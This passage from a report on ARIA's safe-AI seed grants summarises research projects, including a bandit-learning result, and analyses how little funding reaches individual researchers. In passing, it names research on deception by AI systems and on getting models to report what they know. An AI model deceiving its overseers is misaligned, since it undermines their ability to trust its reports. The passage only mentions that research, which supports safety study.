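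Kosoy applied this idea to bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees the outcome. Suppose the true hypothesis is that option A gives an average reward somewhere between 0.2 and 0.9 in each round, and option B between 0.5 and 0.6. An adversary picks the actual average within each range and may change it every round. B is the better choice because it guarantees 0.5. The learner doesn't know the ranges at first, so it will usually fall short of that guarantee while it learns. Its regret is the size of the shortfall:

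regret after T rounds = T × V* − expected total reward

Here V* is the best guarantee available, which is 0.5 in the example. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, proved limits on regret in a more general setting, but they didn't address how much computing the learner would need, so it might be too slow to use in practice.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient learner for a special case where rewards are linear and the options and outcomes each form a ball, in a space that may have many dimensions. The learner tracks a region of outcomes it treats as possible. It picks the option with the best worst case inside that region, plays it repeatedly, and enlarges the region if the average outcome falls outside it. Because the region starts small, the learner is too optimistic about options it has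 little data on, so it tries them.

Their first version plays each option in blocks of n rounds. Only about log n blocks lead to a larger region, and each of these can add regret of up to about n. The other blocks, about T/n of them, add about √n each. The total is roughly n log n + T/√n, and choosing n close to T^(2/3) keeps it to about T^(2/3). The better version ends a block as soon as the outcomes are far enough outside the region, which reduces the regret to about √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this lowers the regret from 10,000 to 1,000. No learner can do much better than √T on this problem.

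Kosoy and Pathak also showed that the special case is narrow. If the possible outcomes form a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle, the problem becomes NP-hard, so almost certainly no efficient method exists. Several other small changes have the same effect. They call the paper a small step towards solving alignment, which seems right because it concerns a single repeated choice in a very simplified setting.

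The paper acknowledges funding from ARIA and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. It is also a clear example of AI mathematics helping a seed project. The framework came from Kosoy, and the authors proved the T^(2/3) result and the hardness results mostly by themselves. They then gave their notes to GPT-6 Astra, which improved the bound to √T. Models also drafted the proofs in the appendix over many rounds of feedback. A small group of theorists can now get further on the same grant, though the grant might once have paid a person to do work such as improving a bound.

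Four other projects are about how learning systems and agents work:

- **Murfet** applies singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different settings produce the same behaviour. Neural networks are like this, and the theory offers ways to measure how complex a network's solution is and to detect when it changes during training.
- **Harwood's** group works on the mathematical foundations of agency. A typical question in this field is whether a system that reliably achieves goals must contain something like a model of the world.
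- **Biehl, Baltieri and Virgo** want to combine two descriptions of the same system. A thermostat is a strip of metal that bends with heat, and it's also a device that "wants" the room at 20 degrees. A safety argument about an AI system's goals has to connect with the physical machine at some point.
- **Pang's** project concerns inductive bias, the assumptions that a learner brings to new data. Two systems can agree on every training example and still generalise differently, so knowing how people generalise could help developers notice when an AI system does it in an unexpected way. This is close to the problem of the engineers and the subtle bug.

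### Structured knowledge and forecasting

Skalse's project aims to find out whether language models can write expert systems on a large scale. Expert systems, which were popular in the 1980s, store knowledge as facts and rules, such as "if a substance is flammable and stands next to a heat source, there is a fire risk". A user can trace every conclusion back to the rules that produced it, which is very hard with a neural network. Expert systems declined partly because people had to write all the rules by hand, an obstacle that language models might remove. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (Garrido-Merchán and Puente, 2025) describes separate work on developing expert systems with language models.

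The rules must also be consistent and true. In standard logic, a single contradiction lets a system derive any conclusion, so one inconsistency among a million rules could make them all useless unless the system limits its effect. Software can search for contradictions, but it can't tell whether a consistent rule is true. For example, "birds can fly" contradicts nothing until someone adds that penguins are birds that can't fly. Better language models should write better rules, so Skalse's project has probably gained from recent progress. The same progress makes it more tempting to ask the model directly, without rules that people can check.

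Malkin is on two seeds with related aims. The one with Gouk at Edinburgh is meant to extract structured knowledge from text for use in scientific discovery. The one with Staton and Kaddar at Oxford is meant to generate probabilistic programs, short programs that describe how uncertain events lead to one another. A GFlowNet is a neural network that learns to produce candidates in proportion to their scores, so an explanation of the data that scores twice as well as another should appear twice as often. This has a safety advantage over keeping only the best explanation, because a plan that looks harmless under the most likely explanation may be disastrous under the next one.

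The SCRY-AI project comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Its full title, "Self-operating Calculations of Risk for Yielding Accurate Insights", suggests that it aims to automate risk estimates. AI systems that forecast well could warn of dangers sooner and more cheaply than a panel of people. Events also eventually show whether a forecast was right, a check that Ward's engineers lack. This check helps least with the largest risks, because a catastrophe that has never happened provides no record for scoring forecasts.

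## How researchers outside institutions have fared

### Where ARIA's money goes

Individuals received 0.4% of ARIA's research funding by value in 2024–25 (ARIA, *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–25*, 2025) and 0.3% in 2025–26 (ARIA, *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26*, 2026).

| Type of recipient | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 47.0% | 38.3% |
| Companies | 43.4% | 21.4% |
| Not-for-profit organisations | 6.1% | 28.5% |
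| Public sector organisations | 3.1% | 11.5% |
| Individuals | 0.4% | 0.3% |

ARIA doesn't give these shares in pounds. It signed new agreements worth £295 million in the first year and £221 million in the second. If the shares refer to those totals, individuals got about £1.2 million and then £0.7 million. The £221 million is probably the right total for 2025–26, because ARIA describes both it and the shares as funding awarded in the same twelve months. The £295 million is less certain, because it includes £61 million for Activation Partners, organisations that help turn ARIA's research into companies and products, and ARIA may have left them out of the breakdown. If it did, individuals got about £0.9 million that year.

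One large award may explain why individuals' share fell from 0.4% to 0.3%. In February 2026 ARIA announced £50 million for the Scaling Inference Lab, a testbed for AI hardware run by a community interest company called CommonAI. If ARIA signed that agreement before the end of March and counts CommonAI as not-for-profit, the award made up almost 23% of the year's funding, which would explain nearly all of the jump in the not-for-profit row. Individuals' share of the remaining money would again be about 0.4%.

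In 2024–25 ARIA committed £219 million to programmes and £15 million to 27 seeds, so individuals would have received only about 5% of the total even if they had won every seed. Their share of the seed money is more informative. If the £1.2 million that went to individuals all came from seeds, they received about 8% of the seed money. Their share may be lower, because some could have won programme funding instead. For example, ARIA's *Funded projects* page describes a Safeguarded AI call for mathematical theory that was open to "individuals and teams".

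Seeds are often large. The average from the same figures is about £556,000 (£15 million across 27 seeds), which is above the £500,000 limit in the calls. ARIA's website describes the limit as "an initial £500k", so it may have added money to some projects later. Most of the safe-AI seeds are probably not included in this average, because ARIA planned to sign them by mid-April 2025, just after the financial year ended. If they were of similar size, together they cost close to the £7.5 million maximum.

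The individual row also leaves out anyone who formed a company or charity to receive the money. By mid-2025 ARIA credited its funding with eight new UK startups and seven new UK subsidiaries of global firms. It also reported that 15% of its funding had led to new UK organisations, but the wording doesn't make clear whether this means 15% of its company funding or of all its funding. Even 15% of company funding, the smaller amount, is about sixteen times what individuals got. Some of the founders may have had no institution before ARIA funded them, though the subsidiaries had parent companies.

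ARIA also pays some people indirectly through Encode, a year-long fellowship run by its partner Pillar VC, an investment firm. Encode gives AI researchers a salary, computing power and a place in a UK laboratory. Fellows do not have to arrange the insurance, get the accountant's certificate or wait for reimbursement. But the fellowship is for applying AI to scientific problems such as climate modelling, so it would suit few safety researchers.

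The low share therefore shows that ARIA seldom uses its individual grant, or uses it only for small amounts. This is still surprising, because ARIA welcomes individuals in its calls. Recipients outside the UK got 14.6% of the money in 2025–26, nearly fifty times as much as individuals, although ARIA reserved funding abroad for exceptional circumstances in its seed calls that year.

### Who holds the safe-AI seeds

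ARIA names the leads of the fifteen safe-AI projects, and usually their organisations, but does not say which of its four funding agreements each recipient signed. The table sorts the awards by the leads' affiliations.

| Holder | Awards | Project leads |
|---|---|---|
| University | 5 | McCreesh; Manino and Giacobbe; Abate; Staton, Malkin and Kaddar; Malkin and Gouk |
| University and companies together | 1 | Biehl, Baltieri and Virgo |
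| Company or larger nonprofit | 4 | Gross (Theorem, with Redwood Research); Dodds and Casburn (Galois); Murfet (Timaeus); Turan (Metaculus) |
| Small research group | 4 | Ward; Harwood (Dovetail); Kosoy (CORAL); Pang (Meridian) |
| Possibly an individual | 1 | Skalse |

Only McCreesh and Skalse appear on ARIA's list without an affiliation, and McCreesh is at Glasgow, so a missing affiliation doesn't mean that someone is independent. Some of the other classifications are a matter of judgement. Timaeus could be counted among the small groups, and "Dr Francis Rhys Ward's Research Group" could legally be a company, a charity or just Ward.

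According to ARIA's accounts, individuals across all its research areas received at most about £0.8 million in 2025–26, allowing for rounding. If ARIA signed the fifteen safe-AI seeds in that year, at most one person could have held a £500,000 seed as an individual, though several could have held small ones.

Five of the fifteen awards went to small groups or to someone who may have been working alone. This is far more than one would expect from ARIA's overall spending, and is the best evidence that the seeds reach beyond universities and large companies. But four of those five leads are listed under a group's name, as one would expect given the terms of the individual grant.

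### The recipients closest to working alone

Joar Skalse comes closest to the independent researcher that the individual grant was designed for, but he was not a newcomer. According to King's College London's *Joar Skalse* page, he received his doctorate in computer science from Oxford in 2025, so he was probably still a student or had only just finished when ARIA's call closed in February. His supervisor was Abate, who now leads another of the fifteen projects. During his doctorate, Skalse also belonged to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied threats to humanity's long-term survival.

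Skalse had also already worked with Dalrymple, who chose the projects. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which sets out the approach behind Safeguarded AI, lists them as its first two authors. In a field this small, a Programme Director will know many of the strongest applicants, and knowing their work may lead to better choices. But Skalse's award is little evidence of the chances of an applicant whom Dalrymple had never heard of.

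It isn't clear who received Skalse's grant. He co-founded a startup, Deducto Limited, and ran it in 2025–26. CorpSignals' *Deducto Limited*, a listing on a company-data website, dates the company's incorporation to 30 May 2025, twelve weeks after ARIA planned to announce its decisions. The company's name would suit a project on drawing conclusions from logical rules, but neither the listing nor Skalse's university profile mentions ARIA. If ARIA met its target of signing within six weeks, it signed before Deducto existed, so Skalse must have signed as an individual or gone through another organisation. Deducto could have received the grant if the signing was late or ARIA later agreed to a transfer.

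As a recipient, Deducto could have paid Skalse a salary. CorpSignals lists two directors, so the company could also have met the business grant's rule on separating payments from approvals.

Skalse has since left as chief executive and joined King's College London as a postdoctoral researcher, while ARIA still lists the seed as active. He had come to the startup from another university. If the seed funded part of his work at the startup, it gave him time to try an unusual idea, which is what ARIA intends. It did not lead to a lasting career outside institutions, though he may never have wanted one.

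Ward and Kosoy also had track records in their subjects. Ward had published work on deception by AI systems, including *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), before ARIA funded his work on getting such systems to report what they know. Kosoy first set out the learning-theoretic agenda in 2018, seven years before the seed named after it. Coefficient Giving has also funded her work, and having a second funder makes payment in arrears easier to manage.

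Skalse, Ward and Kosoy had all demonstrated their ability before ARIA funded them. The awards may still have been worthwhile, since all three were working on ideas that an ordinary research council might have found too speculative. But the awards offer little encouragement to someone with no publications and no contacts in the field.

For recipients with little money in reserve, the speed of ARIA's administration matters as much as the size of the grant. ARIA says it paid invoices promptly in 2025–26 but gives no figure. It responded to 96% of quarterly reports within 30 working days, or six weeks. If ARIA reviews the report before approving the claim, the money could arrive more than two months after the quarter ends.

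### Applicants and how ARIA chooses

Success rates would be the most useful figures for anyone deciding whether to apply, but ARIA reports only that it signed 27 seeds in 2024–25, not how many people applied. The number of applicants for the fifteen safe-AI awards is also unreported. Dalrymple had planned to make only about ten of those awards, so he seems to have found plenty of good proposals, but it is unclear how many he rejected.

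ARIA gives some application numbers for schemes its partners run. Convergent Research, which sets up small organisations to remove a single technical bottleneck, received more than 90 proposals, and ARIA chose two teams for funding. A Cambridge neurotechnology scheme attracted nearly 400 applications. Neither figure is a good guide to a seed applicant's chances, because the awards and applicants are very different from those for seeds.

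ARIA may be able to report how many people without an organisation applied to its calls, reached the shortlist and won funding. It must record where at least some applicants work, since it reported that over 30% of its shortlisted research applicants in 2024–25 came from startups or industry. Individuals' small share of the money would look reasonable if they made up 2% of applicants, but if they made up 30%, it would suggest that something in the selection or the contract was stopping them.

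This evidence leaves out rejected applicants and people who read the contract and gave up. ARIA's list would also omit anyone who won a seed but couldn't afford to wait for reimbursement. The fifteen projects can show that some people outside universities received funding, but not how many equally good researchers did not.

Changes to the selection process may also affect outsiders. Under the rules in ARIA (2024), every shortlisted applicant met the Programme Director, typically for half an hour by video, and the chief executive approved the final choice. The 2025 safe-AI call also promised shortlisted applicants a meeting. Under the rules ARIA (2025) introduced in October, the director considers expert reviewers' comments and contacts an applicant, through a meeting or written questions, only if the proposal needs clarification. The chief technology officer gives the final approval.

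The newer process is faster, which a call with monthly reviews needs, and it gives reviewers more chance to correct a director's blind spots. But it drops the meeting, which let unknown applicants show that they understood the problem and which ARIA described as a chance to bring the idea to life. Applicants whose papers the director has already read lose less from this change.

### Other sources of money

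UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, awards its grants to research organisations. People without one must find a host before applying, whereas ARIA lets them apply first and think about a host later. The UK AI Security Institute's alignment grants are closer in subject to ARIA's safe-AI seeds than UKRI's grants are. The institute's 2025 round offered £50,000 to £1 million per project, so its smallest grant was five times the smallest seed.

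The Long-Term Future Fund, a philanthropic fund concerned with threats to humanity's future, has given money directly to individuals for years. Its grants have included living costs for people still learning the field or trying research for the first time. A newcomer who needs £15,000 to find out whether they are good at safety research fits that fund better than ARIA, which expects applicants to know the problem deeply from the start. An established researcher with an unusual idea and a two-year plan has more to gain from a seed, because ARIA can fund a small team as well as one person's living costs.
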